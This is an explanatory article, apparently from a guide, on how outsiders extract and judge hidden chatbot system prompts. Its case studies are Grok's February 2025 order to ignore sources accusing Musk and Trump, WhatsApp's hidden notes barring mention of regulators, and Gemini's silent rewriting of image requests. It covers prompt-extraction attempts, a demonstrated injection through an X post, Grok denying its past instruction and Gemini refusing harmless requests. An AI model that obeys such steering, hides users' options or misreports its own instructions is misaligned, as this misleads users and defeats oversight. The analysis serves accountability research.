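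The researchers didn't have the true prompts for most of these models, so they defined success by consistency. They converted each extracted text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. One score compared repeated attempts by the same approach, and another compared different approaches. An extraction counted as successful if the average was at least 0.7. All 41 models passed, so the paper claims 100% success.

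That figure depends heavily on the pass mark. The success rate falls to 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. It is also unclear how many models have both measurements, because the full results table lists two scores for every model but, according to its caption, the team recorded the first for only two models and the second for 32.

The content of the extractions gives more reason for doubt. The researchers themselves classified only one, Grok's, as word for word (2%). Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% gave only a basic identity and general principles of being helpful, honest and harmless. Eleven models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the approach. It still scored 0.77 for consistency and counted as a success.

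The researchers attribute models' naming the wrong maker to training on text from other companies' models. If training can cause that error, it can also lead a model to produce a list of principles that is not in any prompt. This matters because a model reached through an API may have no hidden prompt. Anthropic states that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to the Claude API, yet the study counts a prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 among its successes. That text may be Claude's description of its training. Some APIs do add hidden text, as GPT-5's does, so the 41 models may include some with hidden prompts and some without, and the consistency score cannot distinguish between them.

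In the paper's worked example of a successful extraction, two approaches to an unnamed model both produce descriptions of a helpful, honest assistant that refuses illegal requests, with a similarity score of 0.89. But Claude gave Willison much the same description of itself without Anthropic's published prompt.

Zheng and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that consistency indicates a real prompt. They cite the match with Claude Code's software and a score of 0.89 between their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast and xAI's published prompt. In a test with known prompts, consistency also correlated closely with accuracy (0.94). All of this evidence comes from models that had a prompt. The researchers also point out that the extracted texts are structured like real production prompts, but a model that has learnt that structure would use it in an invented prompt as well.

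The same difficulty affects their tests of defences. The better defence, a description of the common attacks, lowered the average similarity to the true prompt only from 0.719 with no defence to 0.587. With Claude Opus 4.5, a simple order not to share the prompt slightly raised the score. The researchers conclude that no defence stopped leakage completely, since every model stayed above 0.5. But they built the test prompts from the identities and guidelines extracted earlier, so a model could get some of that score just by describing its usual behaviour.

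The team concedes part of this in the paper's limitations section, acknowledging that the score measures agreement, not accuracy, for models without a public prompt, and that most of the recovered texts are descriptions. They do not consider whether some of the models had no hidden prompt at all, so the objection remains unanswered. They could have tested it by running a downloadable model on their own computers with an empty prompt and making the same 20 attempts. If that model also scored 0.7, reaching that score would not be evidence that a hidden prompt exists.

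## The Grok instruction of February 2025, from discovery to reversal

xAI confirmed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump on the day users published it, so there is no doubt that it existed. By xAI's account it was gone within about a day of the earliest record of it.

### The week before

Users had been asking Grok about its owner for months. In November 2024, *Elon Musk's AI turns on him* (Morris, 2024) reported that an earlier version had called Musk "one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X".

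xAI released Grok 3 on the night of 17 February 2025, going by the next day's entry in Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*. Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days users were posting answers in which it named Musk as the biggest source of misinformation on X, and others in which it said that he and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, called the death-penalty answers a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

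xAI dealt with those answers by editing the prompt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, points to a line that was in the prompt on 21 February but not on the 20th. It told Grok how to respond if a user asked who deserved to die, namely that as an AI it could not make that choice. Mowshowitz adds that small changes to the question got round it. So xAI had already used the prompt that week, and admitted doing so, to stop an embarrassing answer about the same two men.

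### Sunday 23 February

The earliest time on record comes from a conversation reproduced in the Swedish trade press, in Elektroniktidningen's *Så förklarade Grok sin censur av anklagelsen mot Elon Musk*. Among the instructions that Grok printed was the current time, 03:41 Pacific on Sunday 23 February. The user had asked who spread the most disinformation on X, and also for the instructions behind the answer. Grok's displayed reasoning first settled on Musk, citing its web results. It then listed the instructions, including this one:

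> "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

Most of the search results pointed to Musk, but the instruction excluded them. The reasoning text went back and forth over this conflict and at one point described it as a paradox. Grok's final answer gave no name, on the grounds that it had too little information without those sources, and printed the instruction again.

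One neighbouring line told Grok to leave out citations, and another told it to examine "the establishment narrative" critically. A third told it never to invent information that "the references above" did not support, which suggests that xAI's software placed the instruction and its neighbouring lines below the search results. An X user who writes about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls (@lefthanddraft) published screenshots of the instruction the same day. Walls described it as "part of the Grok prompt that returns search results" in a post embedded by Latin Times (2025).

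A user could therefore have extracted Grok's general system prompt accurately and still missed the line if the conversation had not triggered a search. The question about misinformation triggered a search and brought up the sources that the instruction excluded.

It is not clear who first saw the instruction. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, quotes another archived conversation in which Grok said it lacked the data for a definitive answer but called Musk "a notable contender", then disclosed the same instruction.

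The two answers differ, but both are compatible with the wording. The line told Grok to ignore certain sources but did not forbid it to name Musk, and a model can still draw on what it learnt in training. Some reports misstated the instruction. Latin Times wrote that xAI had programmed Grok to shut down any questions about Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. The United Nations University post *Grok 3's Brush with Censorship* at one point describes Grok as ignoring sources that spread misinformation *about* the two men, which is close to the opposite of the actual instruction.

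According to UNU, the news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour, and Grok 3 later resumed mentioning Trump. The coverage includes no other replication by a news outlet from before the reversal.

Babuschkin replied to users on X that same Sunday. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) includes two updates dated 23 February. The first describes the instruction as an unconfirmed report from users. The second reports that Babuschkin confirmed the change and said xAI had reversed it.

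The extraction took place at 03:41 Pacific (06:41 Eastern). Nolan's article reporting the reversal appeared at 06:45 Eastern the next morning, 24 hours and four minutes later. If Babuschkin was right, the instruction was gone by then, and probably some hours earlier. No source gives the time when xAI added it, so it could have been live for less than a day or for several days.

### How well the text holds up

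Elektroniktidningen reports that several users got the same kind of answer, which makes an edited screenshot or saved preferences an unlikely explanation. But Grok 3 apparently searched X as part of every response, so these extractions were less independent than they seem. Once Walls's post had spread, Grok could have found the instruction in posts about it and repeated it.

An outsider might also have planted the line about Musk and Trump in a post on X that appeared in Grok's search results. On the same Sunday, Willison described a demonstration by the X user Fabian Stelzer in which Grok followed instructions in a post when answering a question. Nobody has produced evidence that the line was planted, but a careful reader that morning could not have ruled it out from the screenshots alone.

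MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that users found the instruction by turning on Grok's "Think" setting, which shows the reasoning before the answer. The reasoning quoted the instruction, so users could see the hidden rule as the model applied it. The reasoning is weaker as independent confirmation of the wording, because the same model wrote both the reasoning and the answer from the same input.

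The time stamp is better evidence that Grok was copying, because it gave the right weekday and cannot have come from training. So at least one line in the printed list came from text Grok had just received, and the disputed line was next to it.

After the reversal, Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources Saying He Spread*, asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and got it to give its instructions. The reversed instruction was no longer among them, and Grok answered that people frequently identified Musk as one of the most significant spreaders. If Grok had only been repeating text from viral posts, the instruction would probably not have disappeared when xAI edited the prompt.

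Babuschkin's confirmation makes xAI's responsibility for the instruction certain. It embarrassed his company, so he had no obvious motive to make it up. The exact wording rests on matching extractions. In the posts that news reports quote, Babuschkin calls the text "the problematic prompt" without repeating it, but he was answering people who had quoted it, and neither he nor xAI disputed their version.

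Grok's answers about its own past instructions were unreliable. When Jones asked it in early March whether it had ever had instructions to ignore such sources, its first answer was a denial and its second called the episode "a blip". The instruction was no longer in Grok's input by then, so the second answer probably came from news reports or posts on X.

### Babuschkin's account and its critics

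xAI commented on the episode only through Babuschkin's posts. The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes the longest of them, in which he told a critic that "the system is working as it should". The table compares his main claims with the evidence from other sources.

| Babuschkin's claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation | None |
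| The employee came from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" | None; xAI did not name the person |
| Code reviewers missed the change | None |
| Musk "was not involved at any point" | None for or against |
| xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out | Al-Sibai and Jones found the line gone, but no source gives the time |
| xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected | Users could print them, though the prompt told Grok not to display it |

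Babuschkin also said that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help", as eWeek quotes him, and told users that the person would keep their job. Elektroniktidningen and UNU both call this person a former xAI employee, but Babuschkin described a current employee who had formerly worked at OpenAI.

The first and third claims fit together awkwardly, because if reviewers missed the change, then xAI had a review process and the edit went through it. Both would be true if, as The Decoder reports, reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live. The employee would not have asked about the line specifically, and colleagues would have approved the update without noticing it. Even then, the employee would not have been the only person responsible.

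Critics challenged this point immediately. VentureBeat quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user, Chet Long, answered that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of scapegoating an employee. Soto was not neutral, since he worked for a competitor and posted proof that he had turned down an xAI recruiter.

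Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly when it could have denied everything, but he did not accept its explanation. He argued that the company was at fault for a culture that let a newcomer push a new system prompt alone, and he suspected that the employee had in fact absorbed that culture. He suggested that the employee may have guessed what Musk would want and done it unasked, or that someone senior may have demanded an immediate fix when there was no respectable way to provide one so fast. He also repeated the policy writer Dean Ball's question about how people would have reacted to an OpenAI prompt that forbade criticism of Sam Altman or Joe Biden.

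Mowshowitz has no direct evidence for either reading and infers both from the content of the instruction and Musk's reputation as a manager. The death-penalty edit a few days earlier supports both to some extent. It makes it believable that an employee would edit the prompt to stop bad publicity, and it shows that the company had just set the example.

Musk was then working for the US government, and Walls thought that an instruction shielding him and the president might raise a problem under the First Amendment, which restricts government interference with speech. Whether Musk ordered the change would matter a good deal to that argument, and nobody outside xAI has been able to establish whether he did.

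xAI also never said who approved the update, when the line was added, or how many answers it affected. That number would depend on how many people asked questions that brought up such sources, and only xAI had those records. The company did not immediately answer Nolan, who had written outside working hours, and Jones had received no reply when her article appeared on 3 March.

### Unprotected, but not published

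News reports disagree about whether Grok's system prompt was public in February 2025. The Independent called xAI's prompts public, unlike those of more closed companies. Nolan wrote that xAI left them open for users to review. Jones reported that Musk had drawn praise for keeping the prompts open. She took them to reveal how xAI trained the model, although a prompt contains nothing about training.

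All of them were relying on Babuschkin's word "open", which he meant more narrowly. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote, adding that users should be able to see what xAI was asking Grok to do. In practice, a user could see it by getting Grok to print the prompt. In February, xAI had no official page or file showing the current text or when it had changed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company did not promise to start publishing its prompts on GitHub until May 2025, after Grok's "white genocide" replies.

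The prompt contained a line telling Grok not to display it, so it was not entirely unprotected. Babuschkin said that without the line, Grok would include its instructions in replies where they weren't wanted. Mowshowitz found this partly convincing, but noted that xAI could have told Grok to discuss the instructions only when a user asked. The line did not stop users from finding the instruction about Musk and Trump.

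Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, wrongly dates the episode to February 2024. The time stamp in the extracted text and the dates on Walls's and Babuschkin's posts all give 2025. Grok 3 did not exist a year earlier, and xAI released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, only in March 2024. The document also presents the GitHub repository as xAI's response to both incidents together, which leaves out the three months in which the company had praised openness without publishing anything.

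### What depended on xAI

The case shows that ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can recover a short, politically important instruction without access to xAI's systems, and that publishing it can get it removed within a day or so. Babuschkin regarded this as the system working, but xAI's review had failed to stop the instruction, and users found it only after it was already affecting Grok's answers.

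Their success also depended on xAI's choices. The company could have filtered replies for text that matched the prompt, or hidden Grok's reasoning. According to eWeek, Musk had already said that Grok 3 would not display some of its "thoughts", so that competitors could not use them to train their own models. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Willison noted that users could not see its reasoning at all.

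xAI could also have kept silent or denied the leak. Readers would then have had a set of matching extractions from one model that searched X, where the text was already circulating. That would have justified strong suspicion, especially with the time stamp, but the company could have blamed an invented prompt or a planted post, and outsiders would have struggled to refute it.

xAI could withdraw the policy of openness that Babuschkin described. By 12 July 2025 his post about not protecting the prompts was no longer on X, so Willison quoted it from a screenshot taken by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard.

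Grok's answer to the original question changed again that spring. In early March it still readily named Musk when Jones asked. On 13 April The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that the question was difficult and inconclusive, however the reporter phrased it. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign that xAI had changed the behaviour on purpose. This time the publication had no instruction to cite as evidence, and the change could have come from the prompt, retraining or different search results.

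## What leaked instructions have shown about steering

An instruction telling Grok to ignore certain sources protected two named people, so readers could see at once what was wrong with it. Most leaked restrictions are harder to judge. Even a rule against helping with violence is steering, because the developer chose it to change the answers, so readers need to ask who benefits from a restriction in order to judge it.

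| Who benefits | Typical instructions | How they can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Recommend its own products; make no statements about its liability | The chatbot hides an option that the user would want to know about |
| An owner or an ideology | Ignore the owner's critics; treat a disputed political claim as settled | The user asks for information and gets advocacy |
| The user | Never run commands that destroy the user's work; never invent details | The developer misjudges what users want |
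| The public | Refuse to help with violence; make no jokes that could hurt a group | The rule is so broad that it blocks harmless questions |

Many lines fit more than one row. A ban on legal advice, for example, protects users from bad advice and the company from lawsuits. In such cases it helps to ask whether the developer would openly defend the line as written, and whether the line makes the answer less accurate or less complete.

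The furniture shop from the earlier example would admit that its chatbot recommends the shop's own delivery service, and customers lose little because they know whose chatbot it is. If the prompt also told the chatbot not to mention that customers can return a sofa within 28 days, the shop would not want to defend that instruction, and a customer could lose the price of a sofa because of it.

### WhatsApp's help pages, October 2026

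On 8 October 2026 Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts and messages in bulk, noticed hidden text addressed to an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Redact then saved and read all 545 pages that the help centre links to, and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Its founder, Dan Saltman, published the findings on 19 October in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026). *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blocks sat near a label containing the letters "LLM", for large language model. Because the text came from page code and not from a chatbot's answers, it could not be a prompt that the chatbot had invented.

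One block was on the page about deleting an account. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only inside the app, on their main phone, with a working number, so anyone who has lost the phone or the number can't delete the account themselves. According to a visible note on the page, WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The hidden text repeated these waiting periods and added three instructions. The first was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The others told the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, and not to recommend using a different phone with an active number.

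The other notable block of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or offer legal opinions. It was also not to refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It could tell users to consult a qualified legal professional.

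Redact has a commercial interest in the story because its customers want their data deleted from services like WhatsApp, but other sources support its account of the wording. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October contains the order about regulators and that the copy from 18 October does not. According to a second-hand account in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), WIRED covered the findings on 19 October, and its journalists checked the archived code themselves and found the instructions there. The totals of 102 blocks and 80 pages still rest on Redact's count.

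WhatsApp did not dispute the text. Its spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, told WIRED that these were instructions for the company's support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had put them in the pages. He said WhatsApp wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Redact still found both notes on the evening of 15 October, UTC. By the early hours of 18 October, all 102 blocks were gone. Cornelißen says they were removed after WIRED's enquiry.

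Breckman's remarks in these reports cover only part of what the notes said. They defend a ban on legal advice, which is easier to justify than the order about regulators because a support chatbot that guesses at who is liable for what could mislead people badly. But as Cornelißen argues, telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp does so itself in its privacy policy for Europe, which names the Irish Data Protection Commission and tells users they have a right to complain to it. The order would also have made the chatbot's answer less complete when a locked-out user most needed another option. It served the company, which presumably wants regulators to receive fewer complaints.

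The neighbouring instructions are less clear-cut. The instruction not to suggest manual deletion may simply have stopped the chatbot from promising a service that support staff did not offer. But WhatsApp's policy also gives users the right to request erasure of their data, so The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) describes a gap here too, though a narrower one. The ban on mentioning privacy law went further than the stated reason required, because a chatbot can name a law and link to the company's policy without interpreting either.

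Most of the other blocks were routine. They clarified terms that users confuse, directed questions to the right page, or explained that refunds for a paid plan go through the app store. Some worked in users' favour, such as one mentioned by The Hacker News that forbade the chatbot to advise anyone to lie about their age. Several others resembled the two that made the news, including one that gave waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for users who had lost their number. Redact found no such notes in the 300 help pages it checked for Facebook and Instagram, which, like WhatsApp, belong to Meta.

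Redact did not test the chatbot, so nobody outside the company has shown that it followed the instructions. Users have legal rights to complain and to have their data erased, whether or not a chatbot mentions them.

### Gemini, Arya and the goblins

Google's Gemini is a harder case because the instruction had a respectable purpose but a bad result. In early February 2024, Google let the chatbot generate images of people. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini appeared to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' requests before passing them to a separate image generator. Users did not see the additions. OpenAI had introduced a similar technique for its image generator in July 2022.

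Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that the AI specialist Peter Gostev extracted Gemini's instructions and described them on LinkedIn about two weeks before Google suspended image generation. He thought the instructions overcompensated for bias in the training data. A user on X also got Gemini to describe the mechanism.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* gives the case for such rewriting. A chatbot often doesn't know who is asking or whom they expect to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one they like. The rewriting also makes up for training images that show too narrow a range of people. It works for a request such as "a doctor at work", but the same additions make a painting of America's founding fathers historically inaccurate.

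Google admitted the failure but kept defending the aim. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president announced on 23 February that the company had paused images of people because some were "inaccurate or even offensive". The Decoder quotes Google's explanation that its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google's account confirms the purpose of the leaked instructions but not their wording. People could disagree about whether the instructions were ideological or served users, and their effect on accuracy depends on the request.

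A clearer example is Arya, the chatbot of the far-right social network Gab. In April 2024 users got it to print a prompt that told it to believe, among other things, that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Gab had promoted its chatbots as an alternative to mainstream ones that it considered politically biased, so it could have defended much of this openly, but the answers would have been just as false. Judging an instruction therefore requires checking its accuracy as well as whether the developer would defend it.

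In April 2026 readers found an instruction that looked stranger than any of these but turned out to be innocent. OpenAI had published the code of Codex CLI, its coding agent, on GitHub, including what Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* described as the whole prompt for GPT-5.5 in that product. The prompt's writing advice included "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

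OpenAI explained the line on 29 April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, its models had increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. While training a "Nerdy" personality, the company had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, which then spread to the models' other answers, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026). Training of GPT-5.5 had already begun when OpenAI found the cause, so it put a ban in the prompt (Vaughan, *The Goblin Incident*, 2026). It has since dropped the personality and the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data.

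OpenAI explained the line publicly, and Codex can still help someone with a database of pigeons. An odd prohibition may therefore be a quick fix for a training fault. Before assuming a motive, a reader can check for complaints about the product's behaviour in the weeks before the prohibition appeared.

### What most leaked text is about

Instructions like these make up very little of the leaked text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) combined four volunteer archives, including Pliny's and Johnson's, into a set of 407 prompts from 62 companies. Of these, 376 were leaks or reconstructions and 31 came from Anthropic's published archive. A simple program assigned each paragraph to one category based on the words in it.

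| Content | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Guarding against planted commands | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

These figures are rough, because in a check of 48 paragraphs the program put only 73% in the right category. But the tools category leads by so much that moderate errors would not change the order. The researchers conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of the company's values.

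They also examined 4,725 lines containing emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". The largest group, 639 lines, was about using tools, while 121 lines were about copyright, 76 about keeping the prompt secret and 56 about harmful content. Capital letters in a leaked prompt are poor evidence of a hidden agenda, because they usually mean that the model kept making a practical mistake or that the company's lawyers were worried.

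The study does not measure how many prompts contain steering, because it has no category for steering. The program assigns each paragraph entirely to its dominant category, so it would probably have counted Grok's order to ignore certain sources as text about tools, since that order appeared among the instructions for handling search results. Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence can have a decisive effect.

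A reader looking for steering also has more reason to search a chat assistant's prompt than a coding agent's. One of the researchers classified the prompts by hand and found that 152 of the 155 for chat assistants emphasised either caution or truth-seeking, while all of those for coding agents were purely operational.

### What users accept and what they want to know

A company might defend an instruction that its users would reject. In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, Neumann and colleagues examined what users think of such instructions. They first collected 1,309 system prompts from nine sources. Only 32 came from official channels: Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft's templates and a US government project for veterans. The other 1,277 came from community collections on GitHub, and 1,107 of those were for custom chatbots built for one purpose, such as teaching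 beginners German. The set is therefore better evidence about small custom chatbots than about ChatGPT or Claude.

The researchers read 41 of the more reliable prompts line by line and grouped the instructions into themes. They then used a language-model tool to find recurring ideas in the whole set and sorted the resulting 240 concepts by hand into seven topics. The examples below paraphrase real instructions that the researchers later showed to users.

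| Topic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role and identity | Who the chatbot is and what part it plays | Advise Americans abroad on their finances |
| Capabilities and subject knowledge | What it can do and what it knows about | Draw a picture when the game reaches a new scene |
| Communication style and structure | Tone and layout | Be friendly and warm |
| Compliance, safety and security | Legal limits, harmful content, confidentiality | Avoid medical, financial or legal advice |
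| Deployment and operation | Tools and technical surroundings | The user has a chat box on the left and an editor on the right |
| Values and principles | Objectivity, privacy, honesty | Never invent details about the user's history |
| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance, thoroughness | Skip low-quality sources unless they are relevant |

All seven topics appeared in the prompts of both custom and general-purpose chatbots. Role descriptions took up more of the custom prompts, while general-purpose prompts dealt more often with tools and operation.

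The team then surveyed 109 English-speaking adults who had used chatbots, more than half of them in Britain or the United States. Only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed. Each participant judged examples from three of the seven topics, so about 47 people rated each topic. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable), participants were most comfortable with safety and compliance instructions, which scored 1.76. They were least comfortable with role and identity instructions, though the score of 2.39 was still on the comfortable side of the midpoint. One participant found it weird that the AI was "treated like a role player".

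Participants accepted system prompts in general but worried about who writes them. Almost all (98%) saw some benefit, most often safety and accuracy, and 84% saw risks. When asked to divide 100 points among ten risks, they gave the most to biased worldviews built into the prompt (16.4 on average). In comments, some feared that companies would use prompts to pursue a hidden agenda or make the AI give answers that benefited the company.

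Of the participants, 68% definitely wanted to see at least part of the prompt, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% did not want to see any of it. Those who said it depended often mentioned medical, legal or financial questions, or wanted to look when the chatbot refused an innocent request. Support for disclosure was high even though 73% of participants accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, and 40% accepted that opponents could use them as political weapons.

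Of the 97 people who wanted some disclosure, 60% wanted it when they first used a product, 55% wanted it after updates, and 55% wanted it in the settings menu. They also chose a format for each moment they picked, making 333 choices in total. Of these choices, 27% were for the complete prompt and 23% for a summary. (The paper's overview presents these figures as shares of participants, but its detailed results show that they are shares of choices.) For the settings menu, 47% chose the complete prompt. At the start of a new chat, more preferred a summary.

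When participants chose to see only some topics, they most often picked compliance and response quality (about 20% of choices each) and least often deployment and operation (under 8%). Yet text about tools and procedures makes up most of the leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues measured, so a user who opens one to learn what the chatbot may not say has to get through thousands of words about tools first.

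Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. More wanted to set preferences or choose from ready-made options.

The survey cannot show how users would react to WhatsApp's instruction about regulators, because none of the examples that participants rated told a chatbot to favour its maker or conceal a way to complain. One example told a chatbot to avoid giving legal advice, which was WhatsApp's stated reason for its instruction, and that example belonged to the topic participants found most acceptable. Users may well accept that reason and still object to the instruction itself.

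### How publicity selects the scandalous line

Most people who encounter a leaked prompt see only one line, which somebody else picked because it was funny or alarming. The goblin sentence has 25 words and appears twice in a prompt of about 3,500 words, making up less than 2% of the text. Willison posted it as a quotation, WIRED reported on it, and PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes the guessing that continued until OpenAI gave an explanation.

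People who read many long prompts will almost inevitably find lines that look sinister but have an innocent explanation. If volunteers read 100 prompts of 500 lines each, and one line in every 1,000 is like this, they will find about 50, enough for nearly one story a week for a year, even if no company has steered anything. The number of scandals is therefore a poor measure of how common steering is.

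Which findings become public also depends on who is searching. Redact's business is deleting data, and one of the two notes it highlighted was on WhatsApp's page about deleting accounts. The note is still real, but a company selling parental controls might have led with the block about false ages.

Headlines can then make the claim stronger. Rijo put all 102 "AI orders" in the headline next to the one about regulators, which could lead a hurried reader to think the rest were similar, although the article calls most of them mundane. InternetUA went further and announced that WhatsApp had deliberately blocked its AI from giving advice on protecting users. WhatsApp wrote the instructions, but nobody had shown that they made the chatbot withhold any advice.

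Some important instructions also get little attention after they leak. Gostev had described Gemini's image instructions before the pictures themselves forced Google to act. WhatsApp's hidden blocks included an order to tell users who had reported someone that the company handles reports internally, and to give them no further steps or timeframes. The order reads like ordinary customer service, and The Hacker News gave it half a sentence. But it could matter as much as the order about regulators to someone waiting to hear what happened to their report of harassment.

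## Whether the instruction caused the behaviour

Redact found WhatsApp's instruction to its chatbot not to mention regulators, but it never asked the chatbot about regulators, so it had no evidence of whether the instruction affected the answers. Readers of a leaked prompt often draw three conclusions at once: that the instruction existed, that it changed the chatbot's answers, and that somebody intended the change. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because an instruction can exist without having any effect, and it can have an effect its writer didn't intend.

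| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction existed | The product's code, the developer's confirmation, or matching extractions that neither web search nor training can explain | One answer in which the chatbot quotes its own prompt |
| It changed the answers | The same questions, asked many times with the instruction and without it | An odd answer and an instruction that seems to explain it |
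| Somebody intended the change | Records of who wrote the line and why, testimony from staff, or wording too specific to have another purpose | A result that suits the owner |

xAI confirmed that Grok's instruction of February 2025 existed. Its wording is also good evidence of intent, because an order to ignore sources that accuse two named men has hardly any purpose except to keep the accusation out of the answers. The wording does not show who wanted that, or whether Musk knew. The evidence for the effect is thinner. Grok quoted the line while reasoning its way to an answer that named nobody, and it named Musk again once the line was gone. An effect is very likely, but a handful of conversations can't show how often the line changed the outcome.

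### The with-and-without test

A with-and-without test measures the effect directly.

1. Keep everything except the disputed line the same: the model version, its settings, the rest of the prompt and any search results.
2. Write neutral questions before seeing any answers. Include some that the line should not affect.
3. Ask each question many times with both versions of the prompt, starting a fresh conversation each time.
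4. Shuffle the answers and give them to scorers who do not know which version produced which answer.
5. Compare the results and calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

The repetition matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) compare probabilities instead of asking which change to a prompt would alter the output, since the output may change anyway. They usually replace the words they remove with a row of underscores, which shows the model that something was there. A tester must also choose between deleting a line and replacing it with a harmless one, which are slightly different experiments.

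Suppose a chatbot's leaked prompt has a line telling it to ignore criticism of a certain businessman. A tester asks 20 questions about who spreads false claims online, ten times each with the line in the prompt and ten times each without it. The chatbot names the businessman in 24 of 200 answers with the line (12%) and in 122 of 200 without it (61%), a difference of 49 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 200), or about 4.1 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 41 to 57 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

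That interval treats all 200 answers as independent, but ten answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. The tester should also check that the gap appears across most of the 20 questions and does not come from just three or four of them.

Someone who asked only once with each version could easily miss this large effect. At those rates, both answers would name the businessman or both would leave him out about 42% of the time. In another 5% of cases, the comparison would suggest the opposite effect.

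Scoring also needs care, especially with refusals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, varying only the political views the user revealed. Two AI judges from different developers scored each answer, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user, while Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and at most 5% of everyone else. Counting refusals as neutral would have made both systems look centrist. A tester who always asks as the same anonymous user may also miss an instruction that affects only some people.

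Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, automated much of the comparison. Their program measures how far apart the two sets of answers are in average meaning, then shuffles answers between the sets many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large. In one trial, they compared Grok 4's answers under xAI's published prompt with its answers under a version of the prompt slanted towards a conservative Christian worldview. The program flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it had not.

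However, the underlying method can also give a positive result because of spelling mistakes in a system prompt. A positive result therefore shows that the answers changed, but someone still has to read them to find out whether they shifted politically.

### When outsiders cannot run the test

A tester needs the model that gave the disputed answers, but companies withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because he had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, before it became unavailable. The version a company offers to programmers may also differ from the one in its app, or include its own hidden text.

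Search also makes testing harder. Grok's February 2025 instruction was to ignore certain sources in its search results, so its effect can't be tested on a model without those results. A tester can solve this by saving the results at the time and supplying them with both versions of the prompt. A later search would return different results, which might include news reports about the leak.

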